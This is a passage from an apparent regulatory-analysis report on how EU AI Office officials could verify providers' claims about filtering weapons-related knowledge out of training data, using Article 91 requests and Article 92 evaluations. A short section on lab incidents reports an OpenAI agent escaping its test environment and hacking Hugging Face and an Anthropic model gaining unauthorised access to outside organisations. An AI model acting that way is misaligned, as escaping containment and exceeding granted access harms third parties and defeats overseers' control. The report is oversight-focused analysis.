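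The losses also fall unevenly across subjects. If biology made up 1% of the corpus, or 100 million documents, and nearly all the wrong removals came from it, the filter would have deleted about a tenth of the biology. A provider unwilling to lose that much will probably choose a more lenient cutoff. The AI Office has no particular interest in how much harmless biology a provider discards, but a very low rate of wrong removals may mean that the filter catches only the most obvious material.

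*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filters that remove whole documents with filters that remove individual tokens, and found that document filters have to discard many more harmless tokens to reach the same recall. A provider should therefore report its removals in both documents and tokens, since a removed textbook counts as only one document.

### Why a provider's own test can overstate recall

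To measure recall, a provider needs documents that it already knows to be hazardous, and these are hard to find in a real corpus. In the example, only one document in 100,000 is hazardous, so staff would have to read about 20 million random documents to find 200 hazardous ones. Providers therefore tend to build a labelled test set some other way. A real provider also wouldn't know the total number of hazardous documents, which is 100,000 in the example, because nobody has read all 10 billion documents.

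Chen and colleagues had no labelled data, so they generated it. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals answer questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, and used the answers as hazardous documents. For harmless documents, they used its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. These texts are probably much easier to tell apart than real documents such as a scanned thesis and a forum post, and the study contains some evidence that the test was misleading. The classifier that scored highest on the synthetic documents did badly on the real corpus. When the team added it as a second step after the smaller classifier, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic ones.

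They also read samples of the documents that their classifier had flagged in the corpus and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This is evidence about wrong removals but not about recall, because the samples didn't include any documents that the filter missed.

A test set can share the classifier's blind spots. *DETER* (2026), an experiment that used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, lists this as a limitation because one classifier both selected the training data and sorted some of the test documents. If such a classifier failed to recognise hazardous text in Russian, it would also label hazardous Russian documents in the test set as harmless, and the measured recall would not fall.

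The mix of documents in the test set also matters. Suppose half the test documents are hazardous, and the filter catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. The filter looks accurate, but the same cutoff would delete about 500 million harmless documents from a corpus of 10 billion. The provider would almost certainly use a more lenient cutoff in the real run, so the 95% figure would be for a setting it never used.

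Small test sets add uncertainty. If a filter catches 190 of 200 hazardous documents, its recall on the set is 95%, but its true recall for documents of that kind could plausibly be between about 91% and 97%. In the example, that would leave between about 3,000 and 9,000 hazardous documents in the data.

Finally, a provider may not report recall. Chen and colleagues give F1 scores, which combine recall and precision in one number. Their chosen classifier's F1 of 0.94 is consistent with a recall of about 89% and no wrong removals, or with a recall of 100% and about one in nine removals being wrong. On 100,000 hazardous documents, the first filter would leave about 11,000 behind and the second none.

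### The effect on the model

The strongest record here is a comparison with an unfiltered model, though the Code does not require this comparison. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of filtered and unfiltered models on equal numbers of documents. At their chosen cutoff, filtering reduced the model's score on weapons questions by 33%, with no significant loss on their tests of harmless abilities.

The 33% is the reduction in the model's accuracy above chance. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%, a difference of 2.9 percentage points. Guessing would give 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance, and 2.9 is a third of 8.7. The calculation is reasonable and the post explains it, but a summary that mentioned only "a 33% reduction" would sound like a much larger change. The unfiltered model also scored low, so the result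 may not carry over to a model that gets most of the questions right.

A provider can also credit a filter with the effect of another safeguard. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) attributes the model's "strong refusal behavior" on biological and chemical weapons to pretraining data filtering, later safety training and system-level guardrails. A filter should affect what the model knows rather than whether it refuses. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model scored 88.4% on the biology part of WMDP, against 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta also concluded that, without safeguards, the model would probably count as "high risk" for chemical and biological threats.

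These scores don't disprove the filtering claim, because OpenAI and Google may have filtered too, and WMDP is a proxy benchmark that tests related but less dangerous knowledge. But if Meta's filter targeted that kind of knowledge, it did not leave the model noticeably behind its competitors. In the same report, Meta lists refusals, resistance to attacks, deterrence of persistent misuse and monitoring as its layers of protection in this area, and says this is not the full set. An official would have good reason to ask what the filter contributed.

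The effect of filtering may also be temporary. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that further training could reverse it at relatively low cost in models of protein sequences. A provider that publishes its model's parameters should therefore report the effect before and after such training.

### Public claims against the six points

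The table compares the wording of four public claims with the six points. It omits Beam because Reflection AI had not yet built detection for individual harms, so there is no weapons filter to assess against the remaining points.

| Point | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra summary | Meta, Muse Spark launch post | OpenAI, gpt-oss passage in Fortune | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard definition | "Safety", with no definition | Biological and chemical weapons, no definition | Harmful content, especially biosecurity | CBRN weapons information, under written rules |
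| Data covered | All text in general terms; crawled pages and public datasets specifically | Pretraining data | Pretraining data | Whole pretraining corpus of the test models |
| Filter and cutoff | None for hazardous knowledge | None | GPT-4o's filters, no cutoff | Small fine-tuned classifier, cutoff 0.939 |
| Recall and wrong removals | None | None | None | F1 of 0.94 on synthetic documents |
| Residual rate | None | None | None | None |
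| Effect on the model | None | Refusals, jointly with two other safeguards | None | WMDP score down from 33.7% to 30.8% |

Chen and colleagues come closest to a testable claim, but they describe an experiment and do not claim that any released Claude model used this filter. The gpt-oss claim is the most specific of those about released models, because it identifies both a subject and a filter. It is also the oldest. None of the four gives a residual rate. Providers may have told the AI Office much more in confidence, so the table shows only what an outsider can learn.

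Surveys of providers' practices do not supply the missing details. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies' safeguards with the Code of Practice. It listed refusals, monitoring, and filters on the inputs and outputs of finished models, but no filtering of pretraining data. OpenAI had published its gpt-oss claim three months earlier, so such an omission does not mean that a company left its data unfiltered. EleutherAI found in 2025 that some providers reported filtering but "none describe their filtering methodologies".

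Grades given to the published documents measure how much a company discloses, not how well its filters work. AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) gave Google's training-data summary for that model a C, with 59.5% for transparency. The section on public datasets scored only 7%, mainly because Google described types of data where the template asks for a list. The data processing section scored 90%, even though the EU template does not ask for a filter's cutoff or recall. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google zero for disclosing its main sources of user data. The second point, coverage, will therefore be hardest to settle from public documents when the data comes from public datasets or users.

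### Questions an official could send

The following questions cover the six points. They ask for existing records and raw figures rather than new summaries.

1. What written definition of hazardous material did your filter apply? Please send each version, its dates of use, and examples of documents that fell just inside and just outside it.
2. Which datasets did you use at each stage of training, including synthetic data and data for fine-tuning? For each one, how many documents did it contain, and did the filter run on it?
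3. Which software, version and cutoff produced the final training data? If the filter had several steps, how many documents passed from each step to the next?
4. Did you reuse the filter from an earlier model? If so, what did you change, and how did you test it on the new data?
5. What recall did you measure at the cutoff you actually used, by topic and by language? How many hazardous documents were in the test, who chose or wrote them, and did the classifier help to label them?
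6. How many documents and tokens did the filter remove from each dataset? In a random sample of the removed documents, what share did subject experts judge harmless?
7. How many hazardous documents do you estimate are left in all your training data, including any datasets that the filter did not scan? How did you reach the estimate?
8. Which tests show the filter's effect on the model? Please give the raw scores, the score that guessing would produce, and the results of any comparison model, including after fine-tuning on hazardous material.
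9. Do you still hold the removed documents, the classifier's scores and the logs of the run? When do you plan to delete them?
10. Which of the figures above did you never measure?

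## Requesting information from the provider

An official can ask a provider about a filter in conversation or in a formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act. The provider may decline to answer in conversation, but it must legally answer a formal request. The Commission has been able to send these requests since 2 August 2026.

### What Article 91 allows

*Article 91* lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, request information from the provider. A national authority or a company that builds products on the model cannot send such a request itself.

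The Commission may ask for the documentation the provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, including the technical file and its account of data curation. It may also ask for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act. Officials checking a filter need this additional information because the required documents can leave out the filter's cutoff, its error rates and the text it removed.

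Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article sets no minimum or maximum number of days.

No EU rule requires a provider to filter hazardous knowledge out of its training data, so the request has to state its purpose carefully. It could say that the Commission wants to assess whether the provider's safeguards meet Article 55, or whether its technical file describes data curation as Annex XI requires. The request also has to be specific, because a provider could answer "describe your filtering" with one vague paragraph. If it asks for the classifier's version, the dates of each run and the number of documents scored in each dataset, officials can see at once when an answer is incomplete.

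The provider or its representative must supply the requested information. Lawyers may answer for a client, but the client remains "fully responsible" for what the lawyers submit. An answer about a classifier may therefore come from someone who has never worked on it. Article 91 does not empower the AI Office to interview the engineers who did, which makes their original records more important.

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also initiate a request. According to the European Commission, the experts' fields include capability testing, technical safeguards and misuse risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the rapporteur, the panel member who leads a task, to get the backing of at least a third of the members, or 20 if all 60 seats are filled. The rapporteur must also show that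 the task is impossible without the information, and that the request is limited in amount, scope, detail and type to what is necessary for the task.

The Office then has two weeks from the day the application is complete to decide, and it must take trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can send the request. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may see the answer, and only for a limited time. A biologist on the panel could read a provider's definition of hazardous material this way, but most of the panel could not. The panel can also issue a qualified alert, a formal warning to the Office, by a simple majority. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, including those under Article 91.

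### Technical compliance dialogues

Article 91 lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before the Commission sends a request, but does not require it to. The Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission describes on its AI Act help site as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. The Office held these dialogues throughout the year before its enforcement powers began, and planned to continue and perhaps intensify them afterwards. It may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

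A dialogue can bring out information that a formal request would miss, because the request has to specify the information in advance and officials may not know which records exist. In a meeting, an engineer might mention that the team tested the classifier separately on scanned papers, and officials could ask about the results straight away. A provider may also be more willing to admit a weakness when nobody has mentioned fines. The Commission says the dialogues are also meant to improve providers' practices, so the Office could use them to ask a company to keep the documents that its next filter removes.

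However, the dialogues depend on the provider's cooperation, which the Commission had no way to compel before August 2026. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI had offered the EU access while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same for its Claude Mythos model. That dispute concerned access to a model, but a provider could have withheld records about a filter just as easily. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that requests for information "will become mandatory" from August.

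Article 91 also requires a warning about fines in the formal request but not in the dialogue before it. If a provider says in a meeting that its classifier scanned every dataset, and the Office intends to rely on that claim, it would be sensible for the Office to repeat the question in a formal request, so that the provider has to check its answer and take legal responsibility for it.

### The requests of August 2026

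The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman as saying that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies.

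Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These included developers that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety and security. Mätzler likewise reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

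Virkkunen told Euractiv what the questions on safety and security covered:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Some leading developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A developer left out of this round may have cooperated earlier, and it may also have given the Office an account of its filtering that the Office has not yet tested through a formal request.

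AFP's report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, so they do not amount to accusations. The Commission's July 2026 regulation on evaluations and proceedings, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), also lets the Commission use its powers before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a new request if a company does not answer, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 91 does not mention a second request.

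Neither Euractiv nor AFP mentions the filtering of hazardous content. Borak comes closest, reporting a spokesman's statement that the requests concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. The questions about training could cover filters, or only copyright and the public summary. The questions about outside evaluators could also touch on filtering, since the Code of Practice entitles evaluators to relevant training data where appropriate. These reports give the topics of the letters but not the wording, so it is unclear whether the Office asked about filters.

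### The follow-up to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission later demanded further information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from the summer of 2026, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

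Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating them. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent requests, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the Euronews report. The Office could also send a request about a filtering claim if it judges the provider's voluntary account insufficient.

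The Commission wrote to both companies again in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, in which a Commission spokesperson described the questions. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The summary does not mention data filtering, so it is again unclear whether the letters did.

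Requesting information in rounds would suit a filtering claim, because officials need the earlier answers to write some of the later questions. For example, a provider might first report that its classifier has a recall of 95%. The Office could then ask how the provider built the test set, and after that request the documents the classifier got wrong.

### Cross-checking the answers

A request for information produces another statement by the provider, but this one carries a legal penalty if it is misleading. Uuk's newsletter reports on an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others, who object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. Until the EU can verify claims about filtering, officials can at least compare a provider's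 answer with the other information they have.

| Compare the answer with | What might conflict | Where the material comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | A list of safeguards without the filter, or test results that do not fit its claimed effect | Provider |
| Technical documentation, including the customers' version | A different account of data curation | Provider |
| Public summary of training content | A dataset or web domain that the provider says it excluded | Provider |
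| System card, the safety document published with a model | A narrower definition of hazardous material | Provider |
| Earlier versions of these documents | A change in cutoff or recall that nobody explained | Provider, at an earlier date |
| Complaints from companies that build on the model | Knowledge that the filter should have reduced | Outside companies |
| Whistleblower reports | A different account of how the filter ran | People who work with the provider |

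Providers' documents will probably contradict each other less often as providers get used to enforcement. In August 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR) advised providers to keep their compliance documents "complete, up to date, and internally consistent". Dishonest providers can follow this advice too. Earlier versions of the documents are harder to change, because the Office may already have copies.

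The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes tools for reporting problems that the AI Office launched in August 2026. The Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models. Companies that build on a model can report its provider through a separate channel. The more general Complaint Tool covers providers of AI systems that the Office supervises, so it suits a complaint about a chatbot better than one about training data. The Office treats all submissions through these tools as confidential.

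A company that makes laboratory software, for instance, might complain that a model explains how to make a virus more transmissible, although the provider said it had filtered out that subject. The complaint would be a reason to question the filter, based on evidence the provider did not choose. It would not prove that the filter failed, because the model may have worked out the method from ordinary biology.

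An engineer who knows that the classifier crashed halfway through a dataset could give the Office strong evidence, especially with a copy of the classifier's log. Officials would still have to confirm that the log is genuine, which they could do by requesting the same file from the provider under Article 91.

Under the July 2026 regulation, if a complaint from a company that builds on a model led the Commission to open a case, the Commission must hear that company before closing the case. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. If the case proceeds towards a fine, the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the documents in the file, including those from the complainant. A company that supplied documents voluntarily is taken to have agreed to this.

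Comparing a provider's documents can expose a false claim about how much of the training text it scanned. Suppose a provider answers a formal request by saying that its classifier scanned all the training text in one run, which ended in March 2026. Its public summary, however, lists text generated by another company's model, which was released that May. The March run could hardly have covered that text. The provider may have an explanation, such as early access to the other model or a second run that it forgot to mention, so officials can ask when and how the text was scanned.

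A false recall figure is much harder to catch this way. Suppose the provider reports a recall of 95% because it tested the classifier on documents that were easy to recognise, while the classifier caught only 60% of the hazardous documents in the real data. If the real data contained 100,000 hazardous documents, 40,000 remain instead of 5,000. The provider copies the 95% into its Model Report, its technical file, its system card and its answer to the Commission, so all four match. Its staff believe the figure, so nobody has a reason to use the Whistleblower Tool.

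### Logs, code and samples of data

To catch that kind of error, officials would need the records behind the figure. Whether Article 91 covers them depends on how broadly the phrase "any additional information" applies and on what the Commission can show to be necessary.

Requests for filter logs are the easiest to justify. The logs already exist and show which version of the filter ran on which data and how much it removed. Annex XI requires the provider to document its filtering, but officials cannot tell from the documentation alone whether the filter ran as described. The provider could object to the volume, since a log for 10 billion documents is very large. If so, the Commission could ask for totals for each dataset and the complete log for one or two.

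A provider could more easily contest a request for code. The official summary in the European Commission's *Article 92* mentions that the Commission can obtain source code when it evaluates a model, while Article 91 does not mention code. The provider could argue that the EU's legislators deliberately reserved code for Article 92, which has its own procedure.

This argument is weaker for a filter than for the model. The July 2026 regulation lists source code among the forms of access to a model, alongside the model's parameters and hosting infrastructure. A filter is a separate program that ran before the model existed, so Article 91 is arguably the more natural route to it. The regulation also refers to source code as one kind of information that a provider may submit when responding to the Commission's preliminary findings. This makes it harder to argue that code is not information, though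 it does not settle what Article 91 covers.

The provider could still argue that the Commission does not need the code. If the logs match the written description and only the classifier's cutoff is unknown, that number would be enough. The Commission has a stronger case for requesting the code if the logs contradict the description or if officials want to run the classifier on their own test documents. To run it, they would need the trained classifier as well as the software around it.

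Samples of training data are information in the ordinary sense of the word, and a useful sample can be small. A thousand removed documents and a thousand that the filter kept would be 0.00002% of a corpus of 10 billion. A request for the entire corpus would be very hard to defend as necessary. The provider might object that the documents contain personal data, belong to other people or are dangerous to send. The Commission could address some of these objections with secure transfer. It could not use Article 91 to insist on reading the documents at the provider's offices, because the article requires providers to supply information but gives no right to inspect their premises or computers. The provider would also draw the sample itself.

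How much information the Commission can justify requesting also depends on the provider's duties. If a company relies on its filter to argue that a model with systemic risk is safe to publish, the Commission can't assess compliance with Article 55 without knowing whether the filter worked. If the filter is a minor addition to other safeguards, a description and the logs may be enough. For a model without systemic risk, the main duty is to document the filtering, so a demand for code or samples would be harder to defend. It would be harder still to defend such a demand to an open-source developer whom the Act exempts from keeping a technical file.

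Article 91 uses the word "proportionate" only for requests that come from the scientific panel, but proportionality is a general principle of EU law, so it limits the Commission's other requests too. The panel's rules offer a useful standard for any request, which is that officials should request no more than the task needs in amount, scope, detail and type. Officials would be well placed to defend a request for code or samples if they had first requested a description, then logs, and recorded why the logs were insufficient.

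Providers may also invoke the Act's exemption for research. Constantin reports that lawyers made this argument about the summer's incidents, saying the exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. Providers could say the same of pretraining, which also happens before a model reaches the market. This objection is weak if the provider has since released the model, because Annex XI requires documentation of how the provider trained it. It is stronger for an experimental model that the provider never released, which could include an unfiltered comparison model. But if the provider cites the experiment in its Model Report, the Commission could reply that it needs the results to assess the provider's argument.

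Finally, a provider can supply only the information it has. Article 91 does not clearly oblige a provider to make a measurement it has not already made, and it contains no power to order a provider to preserve data before a request arrives. If a provider never measured the filter's recall in Russian and deleted the removed documents after training, it could answer every question honestly and the Office would still not know how well the filter worked.

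## Ordering an evaluation and getting access

When a provider answers a request for information, it chooses which records and samples to send. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office examine the model itself, which the Act calls an evaluation. This power clearly covers the finished model, but it is uncertain whether it also covers the training data and the filtering software, both of which officials would want when checking a filtering claim.

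### Grounds for an evaluation

The current text of Article 92, published on the European Commission's AI Act help site, allows the Office to evaluate a model to assess whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. For models with systemic risk only, the Office may also conduct an evaluation to investigate systemic risks at EU level.

The compliance ground applies to every general-purpose model. Article 92 does not define "insufficient", and it does not require that the provider lied or refused to answer. For example, if a provider honestly replies that it never measured its filter's recall in Russian, the Office could reasonably call the information insufficient. The Office would struggle to use this ground if it had never asked the provider for the information.

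The systemic-risk ground does not depend on an earlier request. Article 92 mentions a qualified alert from the scientific panel as a typical trigger, but the Office can act without one. If a company relies on a biology filter to argue that its most capable model is safe to release, doubts about the filter could justify an evaluation directly. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, argued that model access should be a last resort. Article 92 comes fairly close to that for the compliance ground but sets no such condition for systemic risks.

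On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, but it does not need the Board's agreement.

The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests access. Article 92 suggests topics for this dialogue, including the provider's internal testing and its safeguards against systemic risk, so the dialogue could cover a training-data filter. Officials could ask which versions of the model exist and which tools the provider's staff use, and then request access to those versions and tools by name.

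A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and mention the fines for failing to provide access.

### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out the detailed rules for evaluations and proceedings. According to the Future of Life Institute, it entered into force on 10 August 2026. To request access, the Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and sets a time limit. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the limit expires.

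The decision may also set minimum technical requirements, such as how many requests the model must handle in a given time. This rate can determine whether a test is practical. If experts wanted to ask 5,000 biology questions 20 times each, they would need 100,000 answers, which would take about a week at ten answers a minute but less than two hours at a thousand a minute.

Article 2 of the regulation lists several forms of access that a decision may include:

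- APIs, the channels through which software sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define
- source code
- model weights, another name for the model's parameters
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system state while interacting with the model, which could include hidden instructions that the provider gives it
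- all levels of access that the provider's employees have

The list is open-ended, but the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the Commission could not routinely demand every kind of access. For a filtering claim, it could justify asking for more than ordinary API access, because experts would need the weights to train away the model's refusals.

Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraints materially impede the evaluation. For example, if a provider normally suspends customers who ask repeatedly about pathogens, it would have to exempt the Commission's testers. It is less clear whether refusals trained into the model count as a constraint, because they are part of the model.

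On behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* to settle this point by having the rules cover versions of the model from both before and after the provider applies its safety mitigations. The final text does not mention such versions, but its open-ended list leaves room for them.

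Even with that wording, officials might not get a model trained without the filter. A provider that had trained one for comparison could argue that it is a different model from the one under evaluation.

### Switching off the provider's logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the Commission's questions and learn which topics officials suspect. Uuk supported the rule because a provider that monitored the tests could change the model's behaviour in response. For example, it could train the next version to fail those questions, making its filter look better than it was.

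Industry groups objected. CCIA Europe argued that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires, and that other regulators may require them too. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, pointed out that without logs a provider cannot confirm that officials used their access only for the stated purpose. It suggested a logging protocol that both sides agree on in advance.

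The industry's objection is stronger for some forms of access than for others. A provider has little need to log each biology question, but good reason to log who copied its model's weights. If officials ever read hazardous documents in a training corpus, logging who opened them would be a sensible precaution. The words "to the extent necessary" let the Commission disable the logging of biology questions and leave the other logs running.

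### Independent experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. Checking a filtering claim would probably take several kinds of expert, since few people can judge both whether a virology document is hazardous and whether a data pipeline worked as described.

Article 4 of the regulation gives the Commission three ways to choose experts. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and may use the responses to build a standing list, from which it can later appoint experts without a new selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's ordinary rules on public contracts. Direct appointment would be quickest, but CCIA Europe objected that the panel's role is to advise the Office and warn it of risks, so appointing its members raises doubts about impartiality. For example, a panel member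 could support an alert about a model and then help to evaluate it.

When assessing an expert's independence under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and earlier evaluations the expert carried out for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests, remain independent throughout the appointment and protect confidential information. Before appointing experts, the Commission must assess whether they have, or can use, suitable security protocols.

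These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, because the Commission only has to take them into account. Uuk contrasted the draft rules with those of the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the preceding three years. But Uuk also wanted looser rules on past ties until August 2028, because so few qualified people are available. This shortage is especially relevant to filtering, since many of the people who have built a filter for a very large corpus probably did so at a provider.

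A provider may send the Commission reasoned observations if it believes that an expert lacks the required independence or expertise. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this. That high bar would make it hard for a provider to delay an evaluation by disputing the choice of experts.

### The case that access includes training data

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions training data. The case for reaching the data rests on the general wording of both texts.

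Article 2 of the regulation allows access that "may include but is not limited to" what employees have. Some of the employees who built a filter must have been able to open and search the datasets and read samples. If officials can have the same access, they could arguably use the same tools.

The regulation also requires providers to give the Commission access to "all the elements" of the model that are necessary for the evaluation's objectives. Those elements could be read to include training data, which largely determine what the model knows. One objective is to assess compliance, and the Act requires most providers to document how they curated their data. Officials may be unable to verify that documentation if they cannot see any of the data.

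The purpose of the compliance ground supports the same conclusion. An evaluation on that ground follows an information request that left a question open. If the question is how many hazardous documents remained in the corpus, evaluators cannot answer it from the finished model. EU courts generally prefer a reading that lets a provision achieve its purpose, so the Commission could argue that Article 92 must cover whatever evidence would settle the question.

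The argument is stronger for the filter's code, because Article 92 expressly allows access to source code without specifying which code. The code that prepared the training data helped produce the model, as did the code that ran the training. A provider might reply that "source code" covers only the software that defines and runs the model.

If a provider has already refused to send the filter's code under Article 91 because the Act reserves code for evaluations, it would have a weak case for refusing it again during an evaluation. A court would probably hesitate to accept both arguments, because the AI Office would then be unable to get the code under either power.

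A classifier has its own weights as well as code, but the weights in the Commission's list are those of the general-purpose model. Officials might therefore obtain the filtering code without the trained classifier used to select which documents to remove.

### The case that it does not

Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A model is the product of its training data, and it would work as before if the provider deleted the whole corpus. The Commission's list includes source code and weights, which belong to the model, and hosting infrastructure, which runs it for users. The corpus may well be stored elsewhere. Read alongside these items, "internal access" and the access that employees have most naturally mean access to the model from inside the company.

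The broader phrases also appear only in the implementing regulation, which cannot give the Commission more power than the Act does. CCIA Europe made this argument about interim measures and complained that the draft's access list differed sharply from Article 92. A court could accept that the regulation's wording covers data and still find that the Act does not.

Employee access is also an awkward standard. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports an objection from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, that it depends on how each provider organises its work. A company that lets hundreds of researchers search its corpus would have to give officials more access than one that allows only a few. A company that had locked its corpus away after training might say that no employee has access.

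The strongest evidence for the narrow reading comes from another part of the Act. Under *Article 74*, authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems must receive full access to the "training, validation and testing data sets" used to develop those systems, where relevant and necessary for their tasks. The access can be remote. A separate paragraph lets authorities obtain source code only on a reasoned request, if they need it to assess whether the system meets its requirements and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

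The EU's legislators treated access to training data and access to code separately. For high-risk systems, they expressly gave authorities fairly ready access to the data, and access to the code only as a last resort. For general-purpose models, Article 92 expressly includes code but doesn't mention data. A provider could reasonably argue that the legislators left data out deliberately.

The Commission could reply that the two articles serve different purposes. Authorities need the data behind high-risk systems to check that it meets quality requirements, whereas Article 92 allows any "appropriate technical means" for a wider range of questions. But this reply partly helps the provider, because general-purpose models have no comparable data quality requirements. Their providers must document their filtering, but they only have to filter well if they rely on the filter to reduce a systemic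 risk.

On balance, the narrow reading is more convincing for the training corpus, and the Office would risk losing in court if it demanded the corpus under Article 92 alone. The Office has a reasonable claim to the filter's code.

### What Article 91 could add

Article 91 covers information rather than access to a model, so the difficulty over the word "model" does not arise. The Commission can use both powers at once, because Article 92 does not stop it from requesting more information during an evaluation.

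If experts find that a model can explain a laboratory technique that the provider said it had filtered out, the Commission could request every training document that mentions the technique, along with the classifier's score for each. The provider would find it hard to call this request unnecessary, because it is narrow and its purpose is obvious. The documents and scores would also be better evidence than a sample on a topic the provider chose, because the experts would have chosen the topic.

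Requests under Article 91 could also cover how a filter was developed. Orrick's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide for providers, compares the article's phrase "any additional information" with the Commission's practice in competition cases. In those cases, the Commission can request hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts, which it believes reveal a company's real intentions. An early draft of the filtering policy might show, for example, that the provider dropped a category of pathogen from the filter after finding that filtering it also removed too much harmless biology.

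The provider would still run the search and send the results. If officials suspected the provider had left documents out, they could declare the information insufficient and order an evaluation. On the narrow reading, that would give them more access to the model but none to the data they were asking about.

### Inspections and staff interviews

Officials could avoid this problem if they could visit the provider, search the corpus themselves and question the engineers. But for general-purpose models, the AI Act doesn't give the Commission the power to inspect sites or interview staff. An engineer may speak to officials in a dialogue, but only if the provider agrees to take part. Orrick's guide reaches the same conclusion, except where the Commission acts with the powers of a market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products comply with EU law.

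The July 2026 amendment expanded that exception. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces the new provision, which lets the AI Office inspect companies remotely or on site. During an inspection, officials may:

- enter the company's business premises in the EU
- examine and copy its records and data
- ask staff for explanations and record the answers
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires

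If a company obstructs an evaluation, national authorities must help the Office, with the police if necessary. The Office can also order a company to retain data and documents.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a later summary by the same firm, describes the change as a clarification of the Office's inspection powers. But Article 75a applies only when the Office supervises the AI systems listed in the European Commission's *Article 75*. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Article 75a does not let the Office inspect providers about their models, because the model inside a chatbot is not itself an AI system in this sense, though the chatbot is.

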